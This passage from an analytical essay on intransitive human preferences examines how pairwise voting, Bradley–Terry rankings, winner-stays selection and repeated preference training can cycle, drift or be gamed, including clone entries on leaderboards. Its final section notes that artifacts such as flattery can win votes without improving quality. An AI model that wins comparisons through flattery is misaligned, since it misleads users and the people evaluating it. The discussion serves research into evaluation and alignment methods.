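In the running example, suppose a developer adds A′, an exact copy of A, and people compare every pair equally often. C now beats two opponents 60% of the time, so its average win rate rises from 50% to 53%. B now loses to two opponents 60% of the time, so its average falls to 47%. A and A′ both average 50%. The Bradley–Terry model therefore ranks C first and B last, and predicts that C beats B 55% of the time, even though voters' preferences haven't changed and B still beats C 60% of the time. On a public leaderboard, a company could exploit this by entering several versions of a model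 that its main entry beats. The same thing could happen by accident, since developers often test many slightly different builds.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that the standard method for fitting reward models has this weakness. It also includes an example with language models. GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions of Paris and played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. A reward model trained on the original comparisons gave its highest average score to descriptions about romance. When the researchers added near-copies of some descriptions, the highest average went to those about art. They designed the example to show the effect, so it doesn't tell us how common the problem is in practice.

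Their remedy is to give each answer less weight the more it resembles the others. If A and A′ shared the weight that A had alone, the three-way tie in the running example would return. Developers would have to choose a measure of how similar two answers are.

Adding an option that isn't a copy of an existing one can also change the order. Suppose E beats F with 55% of the votes, and a third variant, G, gets 45% against E and 10% against F. E beats both others, so it is the Condorcet winner. But F's average win rate is 67.5%, compared with 55% for E, so the Bradley–Terry model puts F first. Without G, it would put E first. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports a similar reversal in simulated preference training. With two possible answers, the trained system almost always gave the one that most people preferred. When the researchers added a third, it almost always gave the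 other original answer.

### Why people use the model anyway

The Bradley–Terry model needs little data for each prediction. To rank 129 chatbots, it estimates 128 differences in score, whereas a table of separate win probabilities has 8,256 entries. It can also predict the result for a pair that nobody has compared, which is useful when the votes roughly follow a ranking. Hamilton and colleagues give a theoretical reason to use it. Among all sets of win probabilities that match each variant's total number of wins, the Bradley–Terry model has the highest entropy, which means roughly that it adds the fewest assumptions beyond those totals.

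Its predictions are often good even when it is false. Tang and colleagues tested it on seven games and on 1.5 million votes from Chatbot Arena, and rejected it in all eight cases. The evidence from Arena and from the card game Hearthstone is weaker than the rest, because their usual test found no violation in either case and they rejected the model only with a different one. They then compared several ways to predict each result from the earlier ones. Elo, the chess rating system, updates a single score per player after each game according to the Bradley–Terry formula. A more flexible version gives each player several numbers and can represent cycles. The third method simply uses the past win rate for each pair. These are the average prediction errors in three of the eight cases, where lower is better and coin flips would score 0.693:

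| | Average results per player | Elo | Several numbers per player | Separate rate for each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | 53 | 0.624 | 0.637 | 0.682 |
| Chatbot Arena | 23,157 | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.662 |
| Hearthstone | 4,626 | 0.690 | 0.685 | 0.685 |

Tang and colleagues explain the pattern by splitting the total error into the misfit that would remain even with the best possible scores and the error from estimating those scores with limited data. The estimation error is larger for more flexible models. Tennis players have few matches each, so estimation error dominates and Elo does best. The Hearthstone "players" are 27 types of deck with thousands of results each, which gives the flexible methods enough data to benefit from patterns that a single score misses.

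Chatbot Arena has even more results per chatbot than Hearthstone has per deck, yet the flexible methods gain nothing there. This suggests that cycles among these chatbots are weak or rare, which agrees with Xing's finding that a single score explains about 96% of the variation. But both results come from chatbots made by many companies, some much better than others. They may not apply to a series of similar builds from one developer, where quality differs less and a cycle of the same size would matter more.

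Some training data also fit the Bradley–Terry model because of how they were constructed. Pukdee and colleagues show that the model holds exactly if the preferred and rejected answers to each prompt come from two independent sources, whatever those sources are. A developer could take every preferred answer from a strong AI model and every rejected one from a weak AI model, without asking anyone to compare them. A perfect fit to such data is not evidence about whether human preferences are transitive.

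When the model is false, its scores can still serve as a summary. If every pair receives the same number of votes, the scores rank variants by how often each would beat a randomly chosen rival. The three chatbots do tie by that measure. But a developer deciding whether to replace A with C needs to know how C does against A, and the average doesn't show that. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) is more critical, describing the fitted scores as pulled toward the best transitive approximation and arguing that this error "is not benign".

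The scores are also a poor measure of how strongly people feel. Procaccia and colleagues prove that no method can reliably recover the average of people's own scores from pooled pairwise votes, even with two people, two answers and unlimited data. Suppose one user scores the first answer 5 points above the second, and another user scores it 5 points below. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, each picks their favorite 99.3% of the time, so the first answer gets 50% of the pooled votes. If the first user's gap grows to 10 points, the average gap rises from 0 to 2.5 points, but the first answer's share of the votes rises only to 50.3%.

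## Winner-stays selection among a fixed set of variants

Suppose a developer puts three finished variants through the selection loop. If human preferences among them form a cycle, the result depends on the order in which the variants enter. If the developer keeps running the loop, the incumbent keeps changing, and the win probabilities determine how long each variant remains the incumbent on average.

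### The order decides the winner

If the more popular variant wins every comparison, the result of a single pass can depend on the order in which variants enter. In the running example, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. If A and B meet first, A wins and then loses to C. If B and C meet first, B wins and then loses to A. If A and C meet first, C wins and then loses to B. The last variant to enter wins every time, so whoever sets the order also picks the winner, as when a manager who favors B schedules it last.

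Nobody needs to do this on purpose. If builds enter the loop as teams finish them, the slowest team wins.

Chance weakens the effect. With one vote per comparison, the last variant wins 52% of the time and the other two win 24% each. Most of that advantage comes from having to win only one comparison, since the last of three identical variants would still win half the time. With 101 votes per comparison, the last variant wins 96% of the time.

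Political scientists call this kind of influence agenda control. In a committee that votes on proposals two at a time, the chair can often steer the result by choosing which proposals to pair first. When each voter prefers proposals closer to an ideal point and the proposals differ in only one respect, the middle voter's favorite wins, as with the users who differed only in how long they liked their answers. When such voters compare proposals that differ in two or more respects, usually no proposal beats all the others. Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that a chair can then get from any proposal to any other through a series of majority votes, even to one that almost everyone dislikes. Committee members who know the agenda can vote strategically to prevent this, but people who compare chatbot answers rarely know which variant comes next.

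With a fixed set of variants, the order of comparisons has less influence on which variant wins. The top cycle is the smallest group of variants that all beat every variant outside the group. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only member of the top cycle and wins in any order. Otherwise, as long as the more popular variant wins each comparison and no pair is tied, the final winner comes from the top cycle, and every member of the top cycle wins under some order. In the running example, the top cycle contains all three variants.

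A place in the top cycle is not much of a recommendation. Take four variants and three voters with these rankings:

- W, Z, Y, X;
- X, W, Z, Y;
- Y, X, W, Z.

Suppose W is the incumbent and the challengers arrive in the order X, Y, Z. X beats W, Y beats X, and Z beats Y, each by two votes to one. The developer has seen three wins in a row, yet all three voters prefer W to Z.

### What happens over many rounds

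Now suppose the loop never stops. In each round, the developer picks a challenger at random from the other variants, one person votes, and the winner is the next incumbent. This process is a Markov chain, which means the chances for its next state depend only on its current state, here the incumbent.

When A is the incumbent in the running example, C is the challenger half the time and wins 60% of those votes, so C has a 30% chance of replacing A. B has a 20% chance of replacing A, and A has a 50% chance of staying. The same probabilities apply when B or C is the incumbent, because each also has one stronger and one weaker opponent.

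- Each variant holds the place a third of the time. The starting point hardly matters: three rounds after A was the incumbent, each variant has a chance of between 32% and 34%.
- The incumbent changes every two rounds on average.
- The changes go around the cycle. In 30 rounds there are about 15 changes. About nine go from A to C, from C to B or from B to A, and about six go the opposite way. The surplus of three changes makes one full circuit.

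A developer would struggle to notice this from the record of a single run. A split of nine to six could easily be chance, and distinguishing that ratio from an even split would take roughly 100 changes of incumbent, or 200 rounds.

### Time in place and Bradley–Terry strength

If the win probabilities fit the Bradley–Terry model, the time each variant spends as the incumbent is proportional to its strength, and there is no rotation. To prove this, let *n* be the number of variants and *π*ⱼ the share of rounds that start with variant *j* as the incumbent. In an average round, the chance that *i* replaces *j* is

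*π*ⱼ × 1/(*n* − 1) × P(*i* over *j*).

The three factors are the chances that *j* is the incumbent, that *i* is the challenger and that *i* wins the vote. Suppose that P(*i* over *j*) = *s*ᵢ/(*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ), where *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ are strengths, and that each variant's share of the time is its strength divided by the total strength *S*. The chance becomes

*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ / [*S*(*n* − 1)(*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ)].

This stays the same if we swap *i* and *j*, so *i* and *j* replace each other equally often. Each variant therefore gains the place as often as it loses it, so the shares stay constant. No other shares stay constant, because the loop can get from any variant to any other. Variants with strengths of 9, 6 and 4 hold the place 47%, 32% and 21% of the time.

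The reverse also holds. If the variants in every pair replace each other equally often, then *π*ⱼ × P(*i* over *j*) = *π*ᵢ × P(*j* over *i*). The odds that *i* beats *j* are therefore *π*ᵢ to *π*ⱼ, which is the Bradley–Terry model with the shares of time as strengths. Every Bradley–Terry model obeys the product rule, so if the win probabilities violate it, some variant must replace another more often than the other replaces it. Since each variant gains the place as often as it loses it overall, this surplus must pass through other variants and return to where it started, producing rotation.

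This happens even when the majorities contain no cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C, each with 60% of the votes. The order is A, B, C, and A is the Condorcet winner. The Bradley–Terry model would require A to beat C with 69%, so the product rule fails. A is the incumbent 43% of the time, B 32% and C 25%. In 1,000 rounds, C replaces A about 86 times and A replaces C about 75 times, because A is the incumbent more often and so C challenges A more often than A challenges C. B replaces C, and A replaces B, by the same surplus, which makes one net circuit about every 93 rounds. A developer who observes rotation therefore can't conclude that the majorities form a cycle, only that one strength per variant doesn't explain the votes.

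Negahban, Oh and Shah (2012), in *Rank Centrality*, use this kind of random walk to rank options from votes already cast. The walk moves from one option to another with a probability proportional to how often the second beat the first, and each option's score is the share of time the walk spends there. An option scores well if it beats many others or beats others that score well. They prove that the scores approach the true strengths as votes accumulate, provided the Bradley–Terry model is true and the compared pairs connect all the options. In their simulations with 400 options, the method was about as accurate as the standard way of fitting the model. In the running example, it would give all three variants the same score, as the standard fit does.

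Psychologists use choices in a similar way to study how people picture a category. *Gibbs Sampling with People* (2020) describes a procedure in which a participant repeatedly chooses between the current item and a new candidate, and the chosen item stays. If the participant's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, items appear in proportion to how well they fit the category. This spread helps psychologists map the whole category, but a loop with one vote per round also produces it when a developer wants only the single best variant.

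Copying a variant also increases its share of the spread. If somebody adds an exact copy of A to the running example, A and its copy together hold the place about half the time, up from a third, even though voters like A no better than before.

### How chance costs a good variant its place

Suppose there is a Condorcet winner that beats every rival 60% of the time, and the rivals are all equally good. This fits the Bradley–Terry model with a strength of 1.5 for the winner and 1 for each rival. With *k* rivals, the winner holds the place for a share of

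1.5/(1.5 + *k*)

of all rounds. That is 43% with two rivals and 13% with ten. Picking a variant at random would give 33% and 9%, so in both cases the votes achieve little.

Even a variant that wins 60% of votes against every rival can take a long time to return after a loss. It stays in place for 2.5 rounds on average, however many rivals there are. With ten rivals, once it has lost, it is the challenger in only one round in ten and wins 60% of those votes, so it takes almost 17 rounds on average to return.

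More votes per round help a lot. Suppose that an odd number of people vote in each round and the majority decides:

| Votes per round | Chance that a variant with 60% support wins | Winner's time in place, two rivals | Winner's time in place, ten rivals | Rounds per net circuit, running example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 43% | 13% | 30 |
| 25 | 85% | 73% | 35% | 9 |
| 101 | 98% | 96% | 82% | 6 |

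With 101 votes, the winner stays for about 47 rounds at a time, so its slow return matters much less.

But the last column shows that adding votes per round also speeds up the cycle. In the running example, the incumbent still changes every two rounds, because half of the challengers are the variant that beats it. With one vote per round, two in five of those changes go backward and cancel out forward ones, but with 101 votes almost none do. If *q* is the chance that the more popular variant wins a round, a net circuit takes 6/(2*q* − 1) rounds, which is never less than six.

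A circuit takes 30 votes when each round has one vote, and over 600 when each round has 101. A developer who pays for every vote will therefore complete a circuit more slowly with large rounds, but one who runs a round every two weeks will complete it about five times as fast with 101-vote rounds as with one-vote rounds.

Voting theorists have also studied these loops. *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (2021) mentions voting rules that choose an option at random using a Markov chain built from the majority results. These rules are meant to produce the chain's long-run shares, and nobody has to keep replacing a product to get them.

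### An algorithm that remembers earlier votes

The one-vote loop is wasteful because it discards each vote when the round ends, so a variant that has won 50 votes is as easy to replace as one that has won only one. Chen and Frazier's Winner Stays algorithm avoids this by keeping a running count of wins minus losses for each variant.

To take the place, a challenger has to get *E* votes ahead before the incumbent gets one ahead. With *N* variants, *E* is *N*(*ℓ* − 1) + *k* for the *k*th comparison in the *ℓ*th pass through all the variants. If the challenger wins each vote with probability *c*, other than exactly one half, it takes the place with probability

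(1 − *r*)/(1 − *r*^(*E* + 1)), where *r* = (1 − *c*)/*c*.

This is the formula for gambler's ruin, the problem of whether a gambler reaches a target before running out of money. With a required lead of 13, as at the start of the fifth pass with three variants, a challenger that gets 40% of the votes succeeds less than 0.2% of the time, and one that gets 60% succeeds about a third of the time.

However large the required lead becomes, a challenger with 60% support has at least a one-in-three chance of replacing the current winner, because it tends to keep gaining once it has survived the first few votes. It also gets another attempt in every pass. A worse challenger's chance shrinks toward zero as the required lead grows. The best variant therefore eventually replaces the current winner and keeps its place, provided it beats every other variant.

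Chen and Frazier measure an algorithm's performance by two kinds of regret. Weak regret counts the comparisons that leave out the Condorcet winner, which makes sense when people can use whichever option they prefer, such as one of two recommended restaurants. Strong regret counts every comparison except those in which both options are the Condorcet winner. It suits cases where showing a worse option does harm even next to the best one.

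Their guarantee is a fixed limit on weak regret. If *p* is above one half and the better variant in every pair wins at least a share *p* of the votes, the expected weak regret is at most

*N*/(2*p* − 1)² + *pN*²/(2*p* − 1)³.

For four variants and a *p* of 60%, the worst-case limit is 1,300 comparisons. For a *p* of 51%, it is about a million. The algorithm can do far better than this. In a simulation with 50 options, where the better option in each pair always had an 80% chance of winning, it found the best after about 500 comparisons. Still, the guarantee weakens quickly when variants are similar, as consecutive builds of a chatbot often are.

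The limit grows with the square of *N* because the losing variants may form cycles, in which case they can keep replacing one another as the incumbent until the Condorcet winner arrives. If all the variants fit a ranking, the limit grows only as *N* log *N*, because an incumbent that loses usually loses to a higher-ranked variant, so the incumbent changes few times in a pass.

To limit strong regret, the algorithm has to stop comparing different variants most of the time. Chen and Frazier therefore follow each pass with an increasingly long period in which the current winner fills both places. Expected strong regret then grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, the slowest possible rate. They also tested this version on four variants, where one beat each of the others with 60% of the votes and those three beat one another in a cycle, also with 60%. It had less regret than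 seven other algorithms.

### Without a Condorcet winner

That test set resembles the running example with a clear favorite added. Without the favorite, the guarantee no longer applies. Each variant loses to some other variant 60% of the time. By the gambler's-ruin formula, that other variant has at least a one-in-three chance of replacing it as the incumbent in each comparison, so the algorithm never settles on one variant.

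Changes of incumbent become less frequent over time. A successful challenge takes about 45 votes on average in the first comparison of the fifth pass, and about 720 in the first comparison of the fiftieth. As a result, four times as many votes produce only about twice as many changes of incumbent. Incumbents stay longer only because the vote counts grow, but a developer might take the longer stays as a sign that the algorithm has found the best variant.

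Later algorithms are faster, but most also need a Condorcet winner. In *On Weak Regret Analysis for Dueling Bandits*, Saad, Carpentier and colleagues (2024) study weak regret, which weights each mistake by how much worse the better of the two compared options is than the Condorcet winner. They found a method whose weak regret grows only in proportion to the number of options, and proved that in some cases no method can do better.

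*Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit* (Wang and Ding, 2026) reached the same growth rate with a winner-stays method. The method first runs a knockout tournament to find a likely Condorcet winner. It then compares this incumbent with every other option in turn, continuing each comparison until the result is statistically clear. If any challengers seem to win, they enter a runoff with the incumbent. The whole process then repeats with a stricter standard of evidence.

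When variants are similar, the method can spend a very long time comparing two losing ones that are almost tied, even if the best variant is far ahead of both. In simulations where the best variant always won 80% of the votes, Wang and Ding found that the number of votes needed to identify it rose about 4.6 times whenever the smallest lead in any pair was halved. Capping the length of each comparison avoids this, but only if the developer knows in advance a minimum for the winner's lead over its rivals.

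Some researchers have replaced the Condorcet winner with a target that always exists. *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues, 2015) uses the Copeland winner, the option that beats the most others. In the running example, each variant beats one other, so all three qualify. *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments* (Hilgendorf, 2018) uses the option with the best Borda score and allows preferences to change over time. The limit on weak regret then grows roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons instead of staying fixed.

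### The money pump

Philosophers and economists have long used a story about repeated replacement to argue that cyclic preferences are irrational. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and would pay a cent for each improvement. The person owns B. A trader offers A in exchange for B and a cent, then C for A and a cent, then B for C and a cent. The person accepts all three trades and ends up with B again, three cents poorer. The trader can keep repeating this, which makes the person a money pump.

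Birnbaum and Schmidt (2009), in *Testing transitivity in choice under risk*, use this argument to explain why most theorists consider such preferences irrational. But a pump only works on people who keep making the same cyclic choices, and they found almost none in their experiment. They offered people a 50% chance of $100, a 90% chance of $50, or $37 for certain, along with two similar sets, because two theories predicted a particular cycle among these options. In the first of two sessions, only one of 127 students chose that cycle both times in the first set, and in the second session nobody did. Birnbaum and Schmidt concluded that all their participants could have had transitive preferences. This suggests that few people could easily be exploited by a pump, though it doesn't contradict the evidence from Tversky's gambles, which he designed to produce a different kind of cycle.

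Even someone with stable cyclic preferences could notice the pattern after one cycle of trades and refuse to continue. Paying repeatedly is also not always a mistake. The adviser who prefers whichever meeting place is closest to her classroom might pay a little to move the meeting on Monday, Wednesday and Friday. Each payment would save her a walk, even if the meeting ended the week back in its original place.

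Winner-stays selection can turn a developer into a money pump even if no voter has cyclic preferences. The five voters with firm rankings choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each by three votes to two. A developer who follows these majorities pays for every change and is back at the original variant after three changes. Each voter dislikes at least one of them, because no ranking agrees with all three majorities.

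In the running example, a developer who holds a round every two weeks, with 101 votes in each, collects 2,626 votes a year. The incumbent changes about 13 times, which is roughly four full circuits of the three variants. Each change may require safety tests and a release, and users who were used to the previous variant may have to adjust. These changes produce no lasting gain in popularity, since each variant still loses to another.

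Usually nobody profits from this and the money is wasted. But an outside supplier could profit if it knew about the cycle and earned a fee for each variant that replaced the incumbent. Random challengers win half of the rounds, while the supplier could always submit the variant that beats the current incumbent, which wins 98% of the time with 101 votes. In a year of 26 rounds, the supplier would collect about 25 fees for the same three variants.

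## Selection when each winner produces the next variants

With a fixed set of variants, an old version can return as a challenger, so a cycle shows up as the same variants taking turns. If each challenger is instead a modified copy of the incumbent, made for instance by further training, it only has to beat that incumbent. Nobody compares it with earlier versions, including the one the developer started from. The product can then drift a long way in one direction while each new version wins its vote.

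### Four wins and a worse gamble

Tversky's Subject 1 usually chose the higher payoff when two gambles were similar and the better odds when they were far apart. Suppose a developer wants to find the gamble this student likes best. The developer starts with *e*, which pays $4.00 with a probability of 11/24, and makes each challenger by adding 25 cents to the payoff and taking 1/24 off the probability. The expected values come from Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007):

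| Round | Incumbent | Challenger | Challenger's share of choices | Expected value of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *e* | *d* | 85% | $1.77 |
| 2 | *d* | *c* | 80% | $1.69 |
| 3 | *c* | *b* | 85% | $1.58 |
| 4 | *b* | *a* | 75% | $1.46 |

Gamble *e* was worth $1.83 on average, so the expected value has fallen by a fifth over four clear wins. Someone could reasonably care about things other than expected value, but the student also prefers the original, choosing *e* over *a* in 85% of direct comparisons.

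The developer can't discover this from the four rounds. A Bradley–Terry model fits them perfectly and predicts that *a* beats *e* 99.7% of the time, but the true figure is 15%. Collecting more votes per round makes the drift more likely. The probability that all four challengers win is 43% when a single choice decides each round, and more than 99% when the majority of 25 choices does.

How often each gamble is the incumbent depends heavily on the size of the changes. Suppose the loop runs for a long time with one choice per round. If any of the five gambles can challenge any other, each is the incumbent between 17% and 22% of the time. If a challenger can only be one step up or down from the incumbent, *a* is the incumbent 71% of the time and *e* about 0.2%. The student's preferences are the same in both cases, but small steps exclude every comparison in which the gamble with better odds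 would win. A developer who sometimes tried a change of three or four steps would give *d* and *e* a chance to become the incumbent again.

### Selection without a fixed measure of quality

Computer scientists have studied this problem since at least the 1990s. In evolutionary computation, a program makes random changes to candidate solutions and keeps the better ones. Some tasks, such as playing a game, have no fixed measure of "better", so researchers let the candidates compete with one another, a method called coevolution. *Coevolutionary intransitivity in games* (Richter, 2018) distinguishes subjective fitness (success against the current opponents) from objective fitness (quality in some more general sense).

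In most games nobody can measure objective fitness, which makes it hard to tell when selection has failed. *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate* (Watson and Pollack, 2001) avoids this problem by using games in which each candidate is a number or a list of numbers, and higher is better by definition. Noble's lecture slides, *Co-evolutionary Design II*, describe the experiments. In the simplest game, two populations of 25 candidates held numbers from 0 to 100, and each candidate met 15 opponents from the other population. Both populations reached the maximum. When each candidate met only one opponent, the contests periodically stopped separating better candidates from worse ones. Selection then had no basis for favoring the better ones, so progress can fail even without a cycle.

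Watson and Pollack then gave each candidate ten numbers. In one version, contests were decided by the number on which the two candidates differed most. The populations specialized in a few numbers at a time, and no good all-rounder evolved. In another version, the number on which the candidates were most similar decided the contest. These contests could form cycles, and objective fitness sometimes fell. Noble stresses that selection itself, not random drift, caused this decline.

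For example, suppose each variant has two numbers, and the winner is the variant that is higher on the number where the two differ less. The original incumbent is (2, 1). The challenger (−1, 2) differs less from it on the second number and is higher there, so it wins. The next challenger, (0, 0), differs less from (−1, 2) on the first number and is higher there, so it wins too. After these two wins, the incumbent is lower than the original on both numbers.

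These games are artificial, but Bucci and Pollack, in *Focusing versus Intransitivity*, prove that a large class of coevolution problems closely resembles them.

### Where a long chain of small wins leads

A cycle doesn't always prevent progress. Funes and Pujals, in *Dynamic Properties of Minimal Algorithms for Coevolution*, study a loop with one incumbent and one randomly modified copy, which takes over if it wins. Two numbers describe each variant, chance plays no part in the contests, and the same changes win whatever the incumbent is. To find out where the loop goes, take all the small changes that win and average them. There are three possible outcomes:

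- If the average is zero, the variants wander at random and keep coming back close to where they started.
- If the average is itself a winning change, the loop moves steadily in that direction, and later variants become ever more likely to beat the early ones.
- If the average is a losing change, the loop also moves steadily, but later variants become ever more likely to lose to the early ones.

A variant can lose to the original even though every variant in its line beat its parent. For example, if the variants are points on a map, changes to the northeast and northwest might win while changes due north or close to it lose. A series of wins that alternates between northeast and northwest would then lead due north, to a variant that loses to the original.

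In the game where the most similar number decides, the cycle slows progress but doesn't stop it when there are two numbers, no upper limit and small changes. Winning changes increase both numbers on average. By Funes and Pujals's formula, the loop improves about 41% as fast as it would if the higher sum always won.

They also prove that, in games with a simple layout of winning directions, a developer who tries several modified copies and keeps the one that beats the most others usually prevents the steady move toward variants that lose to their ancestors. This can't help when the winning changes average exactly zero, but such a perfect balance should be very rare.

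In all these games, only the direction of a change decides who wins, so the results don't apply to Subject 1, whose preference reverses when the same kind of change gets larger. A developer would see no sign of this reversal in Subject 1's four rounds.

### Keeping past winners as opponents

*Why Coevolution Doesn't "Work"* (Miconi, 2009) distinguishes three kinds of progress that researchers had often confused. Local progress means doing better against current opponents, historical progress against earlier ones, and global progress against all possible ones. Winner-stays selection with modified copies tests only for local progress.

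The usual remedy is to keep an archive of past winners and, in the strictest version, require each challenger to beat all of them. For Subject 1, *d* passes, and so does *c*, which beats *d* 80% of the time and *e* 60%. Gamble *b* beats *c* and *d* but fails because it beats *e* only 40% of the time. The drift stops at *c*, which has an expected value of $1.69. This is better than ending at *a*, but selection doesn't return to *e*, because *e* loses to both *c* and *d*.

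The same rule stops the rotation among the three chatbots, but the final winner depends on which one starts. If A is the first incumbent, C replaces it. B then beats C with 60% of the votes but loses to A, so C stays permanently. Starting from B, the final winner is A, and starting from C, it is B. The developer avoids endless changes but ends up with a variant that another one beats.

Strict rules can also block useful changes. In *The Incremental Pareto-Coevolution Archive*, De Jong notes that earlier methods with strict conditions could stall, and proposes an archive that accepts any detectable improvement and never regresses. Such archives use Pareto dominance, under which a variant is redundant only if another does at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. By that standard, none of the three chatbots or Subject 1's five gambles is redundant. With such an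 archive, the developer still has to choose one variant to release.

An archive also requires many more votes when people do the judging. If the developer who holds 26 rounds a year with 101 votes per comparison makes each challenger face all earlier winners, and the challenger wins every round, the first year takes 351 comparisons instead of 26, or 35,451 votes instead of 2,626. *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, by Miconi and Channon, had the same problem in comparing the champions of 500 generations. It compared only every tenth generation, which cut the number of contests by a factor of 100 and still showed long-term trends. It also describes a test that needs fewer contests, in which a new champion counts as dominant if it beats all previously dominant champions, a much shorter list than all earlier champions.

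Beating every ancestor doesn't guarantee global progress. Miconi and Channon describe an experiment in which Nolfi and Floreano evolved simulated predators and prey with and without an archive. The archive made newer individuals better at beating their own ancestors, but in some conditions they lost to individuals evolved without one.

A larger comparison supports the same conclusion. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025) reports 40 runs in which neural networks controlled simulated predator and prey robots. Three of the four methods drew opponents from an archive, which in one case could hold 25,000. All four methods made progress in the long run, but the three with archives sometimes went backward. The best method had no archive. It trained candidates against some opponents, tested them against the full set, including opponents they had not trained against, and kept only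 those that did better than existing robots. Its best predators averaged 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards quick captures, compared with 0.28 for the plain archive method. A developer could copy the idea by comparing a new chatbot with variants that played no part in its development, such as those from another team.

Another option is to keep one long-term opponent. Shi, Xie and Li (*Governing Strategic Dynamics*, 2025) score each candidate partly against current opponents and partly against a long-term reference opponent, which they replace only cautiously. In rock-paper-scissors, their method came close to playing all three moves equally often, while the same method without the reference moved slightly further from that balance. They tested it only on small games, and its advantage was much smaller in versions with 100 or 1,000 moves.

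### How repeated preference training can rotate

The same problem can occur in repeated preference training, when people compare the latest model's answers before each new round. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this loop for identity preference optimization (IPO), a training method that doesn't assume the Bradley–Terry model.

They consider one prompt with a fixed list of possible answers, each of which the model gives with some probability. After a round of training, the new probability of answer *i* is proportional to

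(reference probability of *i*) × exp(*β* × *w*ᵢ).

Here *w*ᵢ is the average win probability of *i* against the answers in the sample, and *β* sets how strongly the votes change the model. Training keeps the new model close to a reference model. Two more settings, both between 0 and 1, describe how much each round depends on the latest model. *λ* is the share of sampled answers that come from the latest model instead of a fixed source. *α* sets how closely the reference follows the latest model. At *α* = 0 the reference never changes, and at *α* = 1 it is always the latest model.

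Their example of a cycle is rock-paper-scissors, in which each answer beats the next with a probability of ½ + *a*. With *a* = 0.1, this is the running example. Suppose that A, B and C are now three possible answers from one model, that all samples come from the latest model, and that the reference is also the latest model (*λ* = *α* = 1). With *β* = 10, the formula gives these results:

| Rounds of training | A | B | C |
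|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 28% | 27% | 45% |
| 8 | 22% | 54% | 24% |
| 12 | 65% | 21% | 14% |

The model starts out giving A most often, so people mostly compare other answers with A. C beats A, so its share grows. Once C is common, B gains by beating C, and then A gains by beating B. After 12 rounds A is the most common answer again, with a share of 65%, up from 40% at the start. The swings keep growing, and four rounds later C has 71%. In every round, training moves the model toward answers that people prefer to its current output.

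Chen and colleagues prove that the model never settles, unless it starts with exactly equal probabilities, whenever it starts close to them and

*α*² + *a*²*β*²*λ*²/3 > 1.

Larger majorities, stronger updates and more samples from the latest model make rotation more likely. If the reference is always the latest model, the first term is already 1, so any update that uses the model's own answers leads to rotation. This setting resembles winner-stays selection because each new model stays close only to its parent.

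### What other data and a fixed reference do

Mixing in answers from a fixed source reduces the rotation but doesn't always stop it. Suppose half of the samples come from a source that gives A, B and C equally often. If the reference is still the latest model, small swings take about 22 rounds per circuit instead of 12 but still grow. If the reference also stays slightly tied to the original model (*α* = 0.9), the left side of the condition falls to 0.89, and small swings die out. With *α* = 0.9 but no outside samples, the left side would be 1.14 and the model would rotate, so the developer needs both changes in this example.

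A second theorem, which covers any number of answers and any preferences, guarantees that the model settles from any starting point if *α* and the product *βλ* are small enough. For the running example with *β* = 10, setting both *α* and *λ* to 0.5 is sufficient. The model then stops rotating among A, B and C, none of which is best, and ends up giving them equally often.

Training on the latest model's answers can also be useful. In the earlier example, E is the Condorcet winner but F has the highest average win rate, because F beats the weak third option, G, far more often than E does. If people compare all three equally often, F becomes the most likely answer. If all samples instead come from the latest model, G gradually disappears. Once G makes up less than one in eight of the samples, F gets too few easy wins and E starts to gain on it. Chen and colleagues prove that whenever there is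 a Condorcet winner, some mix of samples makes it the most likely answer, but no single mix works for all preferences.

When preferences contain no cycle, the settings that cause rotation can instead reduce the variety of the model's answers. If the win probabilities satisfy a slightly stricter form of strong stochastic transitivity and the reference is always the latest model, the model ends up giving the top answer every time, even if that answer beats the next one with only 51% of the votes. A partly fixed reference prevents complete collapse, but strong updates can still bring the model close to it. A developer who watches only the win rate against the previous model would see this as steady improvement, although users get less and less variety.

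### Theorems, calculations and trained systems

The rotation theorem covers three answers with equal majorities and assumes the developer knows the win probabilities exactly. To go beyond this case, Chen and colleagues used human ratings of AI answers to build 7,497 preference matrices, each comparing four answers to one prompt. Of these, 118 contained cycles and 4,924 satisfied strong stochastic transitivity. They then applied the training formula 3,000 times to each matrix in these two groups. In the matrices with cycles, the swings grew on average as *α* or *βλ* increased, though they varied widely between matrices. Similar calculations for direct preference optimization also produced swings.

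The cycles in these calculations partly reflect how the researchers used the human data. For each pair of answers, they picked one rated quality at random, such as correctness or verbosity, and used only that quality to set the preference. People who weigh several qualities at once might produce fewer cycles, so 118 in 7,497 is not an estimate of how often cycles occur in practice.

The researchers also didn't train a language model. Their formula adjusts the probability of each answer separately, whereas training a real model on one answer also changes how it responds to other prompts. That could weaken the rotation or spread it to other answers. The robot experiments did train neural networks, so their setbacks were observed rather than predicted from a formula, but the robots competed in a chase rather than for people's votes.

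## How selection exploits features that win votes without being better

Selection can also go wrong when the votes fit a ranking perfectly but the ranking partly reflects something other than quality. A comparison artifact is a feature, such as flattery, that raises a variant's chance of winning a comparison without making it better for the user.

### Quality plus artifact

Suppose a challenger is better than the incumbent by Δ*q* and has Δ*s* more of some artifact. If *P* is the challenger's win probability, a simple model of the votes is

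log(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = *w*Δ*q* + *v*Δ*s*,

where *w* and *v* are the weights that voters give to quality and to the artifact. This is a Bradley–Terry model in which each variant's score is *wq* + *vs*, so its majorities can't form a cycle. But a 60% majority (log odds of 0.41) could come from quality, from the artifact or from both, and the vote count is the same in each case. A worse challenger wins whenever the artifact gains it more than the lost quality costs.

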